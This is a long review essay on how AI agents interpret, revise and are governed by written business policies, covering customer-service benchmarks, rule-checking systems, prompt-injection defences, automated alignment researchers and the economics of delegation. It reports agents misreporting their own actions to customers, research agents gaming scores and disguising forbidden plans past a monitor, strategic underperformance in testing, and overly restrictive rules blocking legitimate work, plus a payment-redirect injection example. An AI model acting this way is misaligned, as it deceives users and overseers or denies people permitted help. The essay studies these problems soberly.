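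For the two compensation tasks, the maintainers changed the answer key so that customers who keep their bookings no longer get certificates. The policy stayed the same, so an agent that monitored it for edits would have missed the change. An agent that had revised its reading of the policy after feedback based on the old key would now compensate customers it should refuse, and so would one that followed the corrected rule Choi and colleagues proposed in PolicyBank.

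### Turning a written policy into automatic checks

Yu and colleagues added checks to the same airline's tools, which comes close to the experiment that Cao's comparison lacks. Their system, NOMOS, turns a written policy into rules that a program applies before each tool call. Some rules are prohibitions, which block a tool while a condition holds. For example, an agent can't change the flights on a basic economy ticket. Others are preconditions, which block a tool until a condition is met, such as the customer's confirmation. The program relies only on the results of tool calls and the customer's messages, so an agent can't unlock a tool by claiming that the customer agreed.

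To produce the rules, software first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to tools and to conditions from a list that people prepared, and does this five times. Ordinary software checks the proposed rules, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps only those that a majority of the five attempts support.

The software found defects in 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 proposed retail rules (13%). In one case, the language model turned a requirement to authenticate customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have started. When the researchers switched off all the checks on a separate set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't work.

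A rule can pass these checks and still mean the wrong thing. In a telecoms test, a clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned it into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. To catch errors like this, NOMOS replays the rules on records of earlier conversations. The telecoms rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations, so NOMOS flagged it.

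Yu and colleagues then tested an agent based on a fairly small model, Gemma 4 26B:

| | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke a rule | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail: changes that broke a rule | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The differences in task completion are within the margin of error. But the estimated chance of completing an airline task three times in a row rose significantly, from 23% to 37%. This fits Cao's suggestion that stronger checks make agents more consistent, although the study didn't analyze the tasks with ambiguous clauses separately.

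The violation rates in the table assume the policy requires a customer to confirm every change separately. If one "yes" can cover several changes announced together, the airline agent's violation rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8% without NOMOS and stays at 2.6% with it.

NOMOS also got the basic economy clause wrong. The policy allows cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets, but an agent uses the same tool for upgrades and flight changes, so NOMOS's rule blocked both. The researchers' hand-written rules, which they used to measure violations, contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's review of a sample of refusals against the full policy did. NOMOS also never turned some clauses into rules, and two of these accounted for 21 of the 40 retail violations that remained.

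When a policy changes, an organisation can rerun the process on the new text. The process took 40 language-model calls for the airline policy. The study includes only one small example of an update, in which the researchers replaced a confirmation requirement in a policy they had written for a simulated bank. When they reran the process, only one of the three resulting rules changed. A larger change could take more work, because NOMOS can't express a rule that depends on a condition missing from its prepared list until someone adds that condition.

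### Adding new rules and retiring old ones

An organisation can also use a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request or an answer breaks a rule. Zhao and colleagues trained one called BabelGuard in two stages to imitate a policy update. They withheld a random 10% of the rules from the first stage and introduced them in the second, along with about five examples for each old rule so that the model wouldn't forget the old ones.

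The table shows how well the larger, seven-billion-parameter version of BabelGuard applied the withheld rules. It gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| How the model received the new rule | Simple requests | Disguised requests | AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
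| Supplied with each case | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Supplied with each case, after second-stage training | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.67 |

After the second stage, the model did about as well on old rules as on new ones. Supplying a new rule therefore helps immediately, and training helps further. But even after training, the model caught only half of the AI answers that broke a new rule.

In this experiment, the researchers only added rules and didn't repeal or amend any, so the results don't show whether BabelGuard would stop applying a repealed rule. Zhao and colleagues also say that coping with an entirely new regulatory system remains an open problem.

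An amendment changes the correct answers to some test questions, so somebody has to identify which ones before the tests are used again. After the Omnibus, a question about whether credit-scoring systems must already comply on 1 September 2026 has a new answer, while a question about an unaffected duty should get the same answer as before. New cases should cover the days on either side of the change, here 1 and 2 December 2027. Without this sorting, a correct update could fail an outdated test, just as it could fail CLIPR's check against past decisions.

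The old rule may also remain in the agent's instructions, its notes on earlier cases or its training, so deleting it from one document may not be enough. Deleting it too early is also a mistake. The 14-day withdrawal rule in Huyut's manual paraphrases a 2008 directive, which a 2023 directive replaces on 20 November 2026. The ban on telling customers about money-laundering reports moves to a new regulation on 10 July 2027. Until those dates, an agent needs the old provisions. Afterwards, it may still need them for agreements customers signed earlier, depending on the transitional rules. Each rule the agent holds therefore needs a start date, an end date and a description of the cases it covers.

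### The same model in different software

A correct and current rule still has to reach the model through its harness, the software around it. Huyut ran four models in five harnesses on 156 cases each, for a total of 3,120 conversations. An agent handled a case correctly if it did nothing forbidden and everything required. The table shows the two models whose results varied significantly between harnesses, and the average for all four:

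| Harness | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software looks up the facts, then the model decides | 91.7% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Model uses tools, with the full manual in its prompt | 89.7% | 84.6% | 88.8% |
| Same, but the model must search the manual | 82.1% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| Same as the second, with a long customer history | 88.5% | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| Same as the second, with a copy of the model reviewing its actions | 93.6% | 92.9% | 92.1% |

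Qwen did best of the four models with the reviewer and worst when it had to search the manual. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the harness made no detectable difference. But the evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

A searchable manual is convenient when rules change, because an organisation can edit one document and every agent that searches it gets the new text. But the agent has to find the right section. Agents broke a rule in 17.1% of conversations when the search returned no relevant section, and in 10.3% when it did.

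The reviewer cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without causing more wrongful refusals. It didn't handle credit withdrawals any better, probably because it miscounted the days the same way the agent did. Huyut recommends using ordinary code for rules that depend on dates or running totals.

In 26% of the conversations with a violation, the agent told the customer that it hadn't taken an action when it had, so reading the conversations would not have revealed every violation. Typically, the agent processed a late withdrawal and then explained that the deadline had passed. The scripted customers may have encouraged this by pleading for an exception regardless of what the agent had done, so the true rate is uncertain. Whoever approves a rule update should therefore look at tests of the actual combination of model and harness that score the agent's actions as well as its messages.

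## How much of the refinement can an agent do itself?

When a rule turns out to be wrong, a company can rewrite it or let the agent revise its own reading of it. Choi and colleagues, who catalogued the gaps in the airline and retail policies, built PolicyBank to test the second option. The written policy stays the same, while the agent keeps notes on what each rule really requires and updates them after mistakes.

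### How PolicyBank works

Each note, or memory entry, covers one thing the agent can do with one tool. For example, cancelling an insured booking and cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify for a refund use the same tool but follow different rules, so they have separate entries. An entry describes when it applies, what the agent must check first, who is eligible and what to do. It ends with a "key insight" on how the true requirement differs from the policy's wording. A language model writes the first entries from the policy, the tool descriptions and the layout of the database.

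During a conversation, the customer-service agent can look up entries in the memory but can't change them. Afterwards, a second language model, the Policy Agent, reads the transcript and a developer's feedback, then adds an entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. To choose well, it has to work out whether the agent misapplied a sound rule or correctly applied a faulty one.

Choi and colleagues tested this on ten tasks in which the benchmark's answer key contradicts the written policy. They wrote three variants of each task, 21 for the airline and nine for the shop. The first variant strips the task down to the faulty rule. The second changes the customer or product. The third adds complications, such as a customer who gives the wrong number of passengers. The agent gets the variants straight after the original task, so they test whether it can apply a lesson immediately.

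### What a person's explanation adds

The main comparison uses Gemini 3 Pro on the airline variants and changes only the help it gets:

| What the agent had to go on | Succeeded in a single attempt | Succeeded in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy, with no memory | 1% | 0% |
| Memory, with pass-or-fail feedback | 31% | 0% |
| Memory, with feedback and an explanation of the expected behaviour | 74% | 48% |
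| A clarification of the rule, written by the researchers | 90% | 87% |

Choi and colleagues report that PolicyBank closes up to 82% of the gap between no memory and the human-written clarification, which is (74 − 1) / (90 − 1). With pass-or-fail feedback alone, the same calculation gives 34%. From a "fail", the Policy Agent can learn that something went wrong, but not which clause is at fault. If the agent withholds the $50 certificate from the gold member and fails, the reason could be the certificate, a missed check or something it said, and an explanation rules out most of these.

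How much the agent has to work out for itself depends on how the developer words the explanation. Choi and colleagues give two examples. "Compensation should have been offered for this task" gives the right outcome for one case, so the agent still has to find the general rule. "Compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent" practically states the new rule. The results don't separate the two kinds of explanation, so they can't show how much of the generalising the agent did.

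The Policy Agent's instructions also contain strong hints. One is that a policy may wrongly make one condition depend on another. Another is that a phrase such as "if user wants to X" often describes when to check eligibility and isn't itself a condition. The instructions even mention insurance that is meant to be flexible but lists only specific reasons for cancelling. These hints match the compensation and insurance gaps, which account for 18 of the 21 airline variants. A company couldn't write such hints about gaps it hasn't found yet. But the hints weren't enough by themselves, since the success rate with pass-or-fail feedback was only 31%.

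Explanations helped both models on both policies. With them, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 30% to 72% on the airline variants, and on the retail variants Gemini rose from 31% to 83% and Claude from 47% to 78%. Performance on the original benchmark tasks held steady or improved slightly, so the new readings didn't do widespread harm elsewhere. Two older memory methods, which learn only from successful conversations, left Gemini at 1% or 2% on the airline variants. This is unsurprising, since an agent that follows a faulty rule has no successes to learn from. ReasoningBank, which also learns from failures, reached 23%, much closer to PolicyBank's result with pass-or-fail feedback than with explanations.

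### The insurance rule, revised twice

Choi and colleagues trace how the Policy Agent revises the memory entry for the airline's insurance clause, which mentions only health and weather reasons.

At first the entry follows the text. In task 44, an insured customer wants to cancel for another reason and the agent refuses, but according to the answer key it should have cancelled. The Policy Agent therefore broadens the entry, and the agent then handles the variants of that task correctly.

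The new entry is too broad. In task 47, the agent cancels a booking for a customer who has chosen not to travel, although the answer key forbids it. The Policy Agent then looks for a rule that fits both cases instead of restoring the original wording. It settles on a rule under which unforeseen reasons qualify but voluntary ones don't.

This is impressive, because neither failure contained the final rule. But the second revision happened only because the benchmark included a task the agent should have refused. Otherwise, the broad entry would have stayed in memory and kept passing every variant. In a live system, the airline might have paid many refunds before anyone noticed. Anyone who lets an agent loosen a rule therefore needs test cases that it should still refuse.

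It's also unclear whether the final rule is correct. Choi and colleagues say in the main text that insurance covers "legitimate unforeseen circumstances", which matches the final entry, but under the clarification in their appendix it covers any reason, as long as the customer states one. On that wording, the broad entry was right and the second revision made it worse. In one of the variants they expect the agent to accept, the reason is "change of plans", which sounds voluntary.

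### Whose requirement did the agent learn?

In these experiments, the benchmark's answer key defines the true requirement, even where other researchers had already reported that the key was wrong. This makes testing convenient, but "success" then means agreement with whoever wrote the key.

In a later audit, Cao disputes much of it. Choi and colleagues built their airline variants from seven tasks. Cao finds more than one defensible reading of the policy in three of them, including two about delay compensation, and an answer key that contradicts the policy outright in two others. The two compensation tasks are the ones whose answer key the benchmark's maintainers later reversed.

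Another task in Cao's audit suggests how closely a revised rule can follow the labels. A business-class passenger with ordinary membership complains about a delay, and the labeled answer is to offer no compensation. The policy lists business class as one way to qualify, but the clarification by Choi and colleagues leaves it out, so it happens to agree with this label too. They don't explain the omission, which may be an oversight. But an agent that tried to fit every label could arrive at the same rule, and a passenger entitled to compensation under the policy's list would lose it.

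The experiments therefore show that an agent can infer a consistent rule from one authority's decisions. This is useful if that authority decides what the airline requires. But if the answer key records one annotator's choice between two reasonable readings, the agent will learn that choice and store it as a "key insight" about the airline's intentions.

The quality of the feedback matters for the same reason. Choi and colleagues assume that a trusted developer or tester supplies it before the agent deals with any customers, and leave mistaken or malicious feedback to future work. An agent has no obvious way to tell a mistaken explanation from a correct one, because both conflict with the written policy. After release, complaints from passengers, who have no authority over the rule, would make the problem harder.

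### Checking a revision before it takes effect

*AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that puts checks between a proposed revision and the agent's behaviour. A subject-matter expert corrects the agent in ordinary language, and a language model turns the correction into a rule. The working version processes invoices. It leaves the original agent unchanged and applies the new rules to its output, so a company can compare the original and corrected results and switch off any rule that causes trouble.

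Suppose the agent keeps rejecting one firm's invoices because it looks for the hours worked in the wrong document. The expert explains what should have happened, and the language model drafts a rule that specifies when to step in and what to change. Ordinary software checks that the rule is in a valid format and applies to that invoice, then runs it on a sample of other cases. If the rule would affect any of those, the language model narrows it, perhaps by adding the firm's name or a range of amounts. After three rounds at most, the rule goes to the expert, with a warning if it still affects other cases. It takes effect only if the expert approves.

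These checks show that a rule applies where the expert wanted it and mostly not elsewhere. Omran and colleagues say this guarantees the rule's correctness, but the expert's correction could itself be wrong. Narrowing a rule can also be a mistake. If another firm's invoice matches the draft rule because the agent made the same error there, limiting the rule to the first firm leaves the second error in place. The likely result is the kind of case-by-case repair that the airline benchmark's maintainers made. Omran and colleagues offer the working software as evidence that the framework is practical, but they don't measure how often its rules are right.

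Agent Gym also has a component that looks for mistakes without waiting for an expert. It compares the agent's decisions with a written rules book and reports a violation only if three separate checks by a language model agree. It can catch misapplied rules but not faulty ones, because it uses the rules book as its standard.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) do measure results in *ActGov*, but for a different kind of rule, one meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill, and the email with the bill may contain text telling the agent to send the money to a different account.

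ActGov describes each proposed action with a fixed set of facts, such as whether the action sends money and whether the recipient's details came from the user or from an untrusted document. A language model drafts rules about these facts, such as blocking payments to a recipient who appears only in untrusted text. After each round of testing, the model proposes a patch. Under its instructions, it should prefer the smallest patch that fixes the failure, and it may use evidence from attacks to remove permissions but never to add them.

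A program called a solver then checks the rules against safety requirements that people have set in advance. Let r be a combination of facts and v the verdict, such as "allow" or "deny". The solver searches for

a possible r and a v such that P(r, v) is true and A(r, v) is false

where P(r, v) means that the rules give verdict v in situation r, and A(r, v) means that this verdict meets the safety requirement. If the solver finds such a pair, it has found a concrete situation in which the rules are unsafe, and the language model has to revise them. If no such pair exists, the rules can go to an administrator for confirmation.

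Zhang and colleagues tested the finished rules on tasks that the language model hadn't seen. The table shows the results for an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentDyn, a test in which the agent often has to take legitimate details from outside documents:

| Rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
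| Drafted by GPT-5.5, with human review | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| Drafted by DeepSeek V4 Pro, without human review | 53.3% | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| Drafted for a different test, AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |

The rules stopped nearly all the attacks, with or without human review, but they also blocked varying amounts of legitimate work. When two weaker models drafted the rules without review, the agent completed only about 30% of tasks. The amount of work blocked also depends on the agent. When nobody attacked it, an agent based on Qwen3.6 Flash completed as many tasks with human-reviewed rules as with no rules.

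The difference between 60.0% and 53.3% may not be due to human review, because the reviewed rules also came from a different model, which had twice as many training examples and ten rounds of revision instead of five. To show what the reviewer contributed, the study would need a comparison that removes only the reviewer.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem with leaving such rules to a model. In unfamiliar situations, the rules block almost everything, including most of what users want. A company that measured only successful attacks would think these rules were the best.

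The solver's guarantee has limits too. It covers only the safety requirements that people thought to state, and it assumes that the facts are right. A language model supplies some of those facts, including where a recipient's details came from, and can get them wrong. Yu and colleagues ran into the first limit with NOMOS. Their checking program didn't cover some clauses of the policy, so it passed 14 actions that a language model flagged when comparing a sample of the agent's actions with the full policy.

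### From reward functions to automated researchers

The agents described so far revise notes and rules. An older line of research automates writing the reward function. In 2023, researchers at NVIDIA and several universities introduced Eureka, which had GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code. Eureka trained simulated robots on each function with ordinary reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 used the results to write better functions. People still supplied the measure of success for each task, so Eureka automated only the search for a reward function that was a good proxy for that measure.

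More recent systems use a similar loop to change how language models behave. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduces safety failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human involvement. Anthropic also reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In this study, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in documents. The agents changed the models' behaviour directly through training, rather than by editing a written policy.

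For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A separate model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score, and shared the result with the others before trying again.

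The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on a test with a perfect score of 1, it has closed 0.75 of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. With two tests, that is the square root of their product, so a method that closes 0.9 of one gap and 0.4 of the other scores 0.6. A method that closes 0.9 of one gap and none of the other scores zero, which discourages agents from improving on one test and neglecting the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

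For all ten failures, the leading method improved results on a further test that the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't generalise, so the choice of tests, which people made, matters a great deal.

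Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

These figures don't show that the agents are better researchers. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to test it or try again, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Because the scores are noisy, picking the highest of so many also inflates the agents' result. Chen and colleagues say they interpret the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

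A fairer comparison gave some agents a human idea to start from and let others choose their own direction. Over 30 runs of each kind, the two groups did about equally well. Human input made a much bigger difference in PolicyBank, where people contributed something else. Its developers explained what the right behaviour was, which the agent couldn't easily discover from a "fail". In Chen and colleagues' study, the tests had already defined good behaviour, and the human ideas were about how to achieve it, which agents that can try a hundred methods don't need much help with.

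A monitoring model found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Some built training data that imitated the tests, and some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. But the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on a high score might hide its cheating better.

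In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only around 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the two models are about equally safe. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title is more accurate because the method needs a failure that people can already measure.

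### Can agents write the tests as well?

Once someone points out a failure, current agents can often find the responsible clause and draft a sensible revision. There is less evidence that they can write tests that show whether the revision is right. Language models helped Choi and colleagues look for gaps, but the researchers wrote the clarifications themselves. Cao used AI tools to suggest ambiguous clauses, then classified them without relying on the tools' judgement. ActGov's solver produces new test cases by finding situations where the rules are unsafe, but only for requirements that people have already stated. Chen and colleagues list as future research a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

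Each existing test also tends to reward changing rules in one direction. PolicyBank's agent succeeds by loosening rules that are too strict, while ActGov's agent succeeds against attacks by tightening them. A real rulebook needs both kinds of change, sometimes in the same clause. None of these studies followed an agent through months of revisions in which several managers gave conflicting explanations and the official policy changed after the agent wrote its notes, so they don't show whether revisions that are harmless alone might cause problems when many are combined.

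A company could give an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose doing this one skill at a time. An agent moves up a level only if people have been correcting it less often and somebody authorises the move, and it drops back automatically if its work gets worse. Their pilot, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a language model as the judge, measured the quality of the agent's answers, not whether agents that earned more freedom under this scheme used it well.

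## Which decisions need human expertise or authority?

A company might keep a person in charge of a decision because she knows something the agent can't observe, because she has better judgment, or because the decision is hers to make. These reasons often overlap. When an airline manager explains that the $50 certificate never depended on changing a booking, she tells the agent what the airline meant, and she also has the authority to settle the question. PolicyBank's agent did far better when given such an explanation than when told only "fail".

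As models improve, the argument from judgement gets weaker. If a manager contributes only by counting days or weighing evidence more carefully than the agent, a better agent can replace her. The argument from knowledge may weaken too, because a better agent asks better questions and learns more from the records it has. But no amount of skill will let an agent discover a promise that the manager made to a customer by phone and never wrote down.

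Authority, unlike expertise, doesn't depend on who would decide better. An agent that predicts the manager's rulings with 99% accuracy still needs her permission to rule in her place. If her own job allows it, she can give that permission, for instance by letting the agent issue certificates without asking her.

The manager can also lose control without giving permission. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. If an agent picks the three options the manager sees and describes their trade-offs, she may make few of the decisions she signs. Sunehag (2026) warns in *From Grind to Grasp* that groups of agents can also develop goals beyond their assigned tasks, such as keeping the group going. Sunehag recommends training agents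 to leave authority over such arrangements with their users, even when other agents try to redirect them.

### When a biased agent is worth using

Economists have a simple model of when to hand a decision to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Suppose the right compensation for a delay, θ, varies from passenger to passenger. If the airline pays a, it loses (a − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The agent examines each case and knows θ, but it prefers to pay b more than the airline would. It pays θ + b, and the airline loses

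(θ + b − θ)² = b²

A manager who has no time to examine each case pays the average amount every time. Her expected loss is the average squared distance between θ and its mean, which is the variance of θ. The airline should therefore delegate if b² is smaller than the variance. With amounts in tens of dollars and a variance of 4:

| Who decides | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The manager, who always pays the average | 4 |
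| An agent that overpays by $15 (b = 1.5) | 2.25 |
| An agent that overpays by $25 (b = 2.5) | 6.25 |

The two are equal when the agent overpays by $20. The bias may also vary with the case, as *Delegation without Priors* (2026) allows for, so an agent that is nearly unbiased on small claims could still be too generous on large ones.

In practice, the airline doesn't know b. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) uses the same squared loss for AI agents whose bias is uncertain. If such an agent chooses freely, the expected loss is the square of its average bias plus the variance of that bias. An agent that is equally likely to overpay by nothing or by $30 has an average bias of 1.5, like the first agent in the table, but its expected loss is (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5. The manager should keep that decision. She could safely delegate it if she found out that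 her agent was the unbiased type.

Testing may not reveal an agent's ability and bias to the principal, because the agent can deliberately underperform, although it can't fake a skill it lacks. In a simple case where more capable agents are less biased, Bergemann and colleagues show that a well-designed arrangement gives the principal as good a result as if she knew each agent's ability and bias. Where more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help her, and she can do no better than give every agent the same set of permitted actions.

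The manager could also ask the agent for advice and decide herself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that she does better to delegate if the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. Keeping a veto also typically leaves her worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme, so an approval step can hurt. But these results concern agents who choose what to reveal with their own interests in mind, and a language model may not behave that way.

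Whether to delegate a decision also depends on how much the agent trusts its own information. According to *Confidence and Organizations* (2026), a principal should never delegate to an agent that is biased on average and extremely underconfident, because the agent brings its bias to the decision but hardly uses what it knows. Delegating to an extremely overconfident agent can still be worthwhile. In one example, it has an expected payoff of −17.89, compared with −25 when the principal decides alone.

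All these results assume that the agent knows more than the manager. This is plausible for fares and flight records. But the manager knows what the airline meant by its own rule, or can decide it, while the agent has to guess. Even a completely unbiased agent therefore makes worse decisions about the rule's meaning than she does.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, extend this comparison to principals who are unsure of both the agent's beliefs and its values. They conclude that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she would agree with the agent's preferences in every choice once she learned what it believes and values. Handing over one type of decision requires much less, because the agent's better information can make up for some difference in values.

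One of their examples shows how close the balance can be. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob first learns one amount that the box does not contain. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box closed whenever only −5 and 3 remained, and she would average 2.33. But half the time Bob gets an extra 4 from opening the box, and half the time opening it costs him 3. With this Bob deciding, Alice averages 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though he knows more. (Herrmann and colleagues report a wider gap, partly because their total for Bob omits two of the gains in their own list of outcomes.)

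They also consider an agent's reach, meaning which decisions are available to it. Suppose Alice and Bob now have the same beliefs and values, but she has access to three boxes and he has access to those plus two better ones. If both choose sensibly, Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob averages 1.9. He could charge her 1 per box and she would still gain by using him. A travel agent that can search thousands of fares has this advantage over a customer who searches ten. Greater reach can also do harm, since an agent with access to much worse options can choose those too.

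Alice could find out whether to delegate by trying it repeatedly and comparing results. Herrmann and colleagues point out that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. An airline can accept a few mistaken $50 certificates while it learns, but not a few mistaken decisions about safety.

### The best delegate may not be the best agent

A person who delegates only some decisions needs an agent that is good at those. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight-booking agent whose users never let it book business trips, because those depend on company guidelines and the traveller's itinerary. The designer should then stop training the agent on business trips, even if this makes it worse at booking them.

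They illustrate the point with a grid of 16 equally likely situations. In terms of flights, the traveller can tell apart four types of trip but not four states of the market, while the agent can tell apart the states of the market but not the types of trip. The right price depends on both, except for one type of trip where it is always 40, so the traveller handles that type perfectly. The loss is again the squared error. Working through their grid gives these average losses:

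| Agent | Agent handles every trip | Traveller keeps the type she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to do well on every trip | 202 | 54.5 |
| Designed for the other three types | 268 | 5.3 |

On its own, the specialised agent is worse than the general one, but it is about ten times better as a delegate. However, if the traveller delegates the type of trip she should have kept, its average loss is 1,049, against 590 for the general agent. Greenwood and colleagues assume that people know where the agent outperforms them, perhaps from experience. That may be optimistic, because Ellis and Huang's participants couldn't reliably tell whether their choices or their instructions guided an AI better.

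### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies that have more expertise but may not share the legislature's aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for rules about when to let AI systems help govern AI. Much of the argument would also apply to a company's AI agent.

Congress may delegate power to an agency for specific, limited purposes, and it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. On questions of major significance, it must be extremely explicit about which powers it is delegating. An airline that told its AI agent to "deal with delays" would be granting power without such a principle. The instruction "Compensate passengers for delays we caused, so that they fly with us again" would at least give the agent something to apply to new cases.

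The law also relies on procedure, because judges often lack the expertise to tell whether an agency reached the right answer. They can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its actual reasons, rather than a plausible justification invented afterwards. Before making a rule, an agency generally has to notify the public and consider comments, which can provide local knowledge that the agency lacks. In 2024, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws they administer. The equivalent for an airline would be to not let its AI agent make the final decision about the scope of the agent's permissions.

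Caputo applies these ideas to the thresholds at which an AI company must carry out a full risk evaluation. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. A company could also let an AI system allocate the staff who test its models for weaknesses, as long as the system explains its choices and people approve any very large shift. Caputo suggests that people should design the most critical risk thresholds, or at least closely instruct and oversee any AI system that does so.

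Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many AI governance problems. The requirement for guidance is weak in practice, since the Supreme Court last struck down a statute for lacking an intelligible principle in 1935. The duty to give reasons is harder to enforce against a language model because, as Sunehag notes, the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect what determined its answer. Caputo hopes that monitoring and research into models' internal workings will eventually reveal more about an AI system's reasons than courts can learn about an agency's, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

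Judicial review also works because the court is separate from the agency. If a company has a copy of the same model review the agent's decisions, both may make the same mistakes, as Huyut's agent and reviewer probably did when they counted withdrawal periods. Public comment takes months, whereas an agent can revise its notes after every conversation, so a company would have to group revisions into batches to give the people affected a chance to object.

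The analogy with administrative law is weakest on expertise. Congress delegates technical questions to people who understand them better. An airline's AI agent may understand fares better than the airline's managers, but it doesn't know better than they do what the airline wants. Administrative law is therefore a good model for letting an agent choose how to pursue a settled aim, but not for letting it work out the aim.

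### What people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Between April and July 2026, each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

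| Area | Average score | Wanted none | Wanted the entire amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with an increase of 0.47 in the amount they wanted to delegate. Expected savings and previous use of AI for the same task also went with more delegation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the analysis controlled for the other factors. These are correlations from hypothetical questions, so they don't show that raising trust would make people delegate more.

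Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should work. In 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and 25.6% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to delegate the work and keep the final say. But only 8.8% of answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the quotations suggest. Other respondents may have assumed they would have the final say without mentioning it.

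The sample was also unusually comfortable with AI. About 62% had a positive attitude toward it and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so Americans in general might want to delegate less.

These preferences largely determine whether a person or an agent should do a personal task. A traveller who enjoys planning her holidays can keep doing it even if an agent would plan them better, because the holiday is hers. Preferences count for less when a decision affects someone else. A manager may be delighted to stop ruling on refunds, but that doesn't change what the airline owes its passengers.

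### What experts add to written rules

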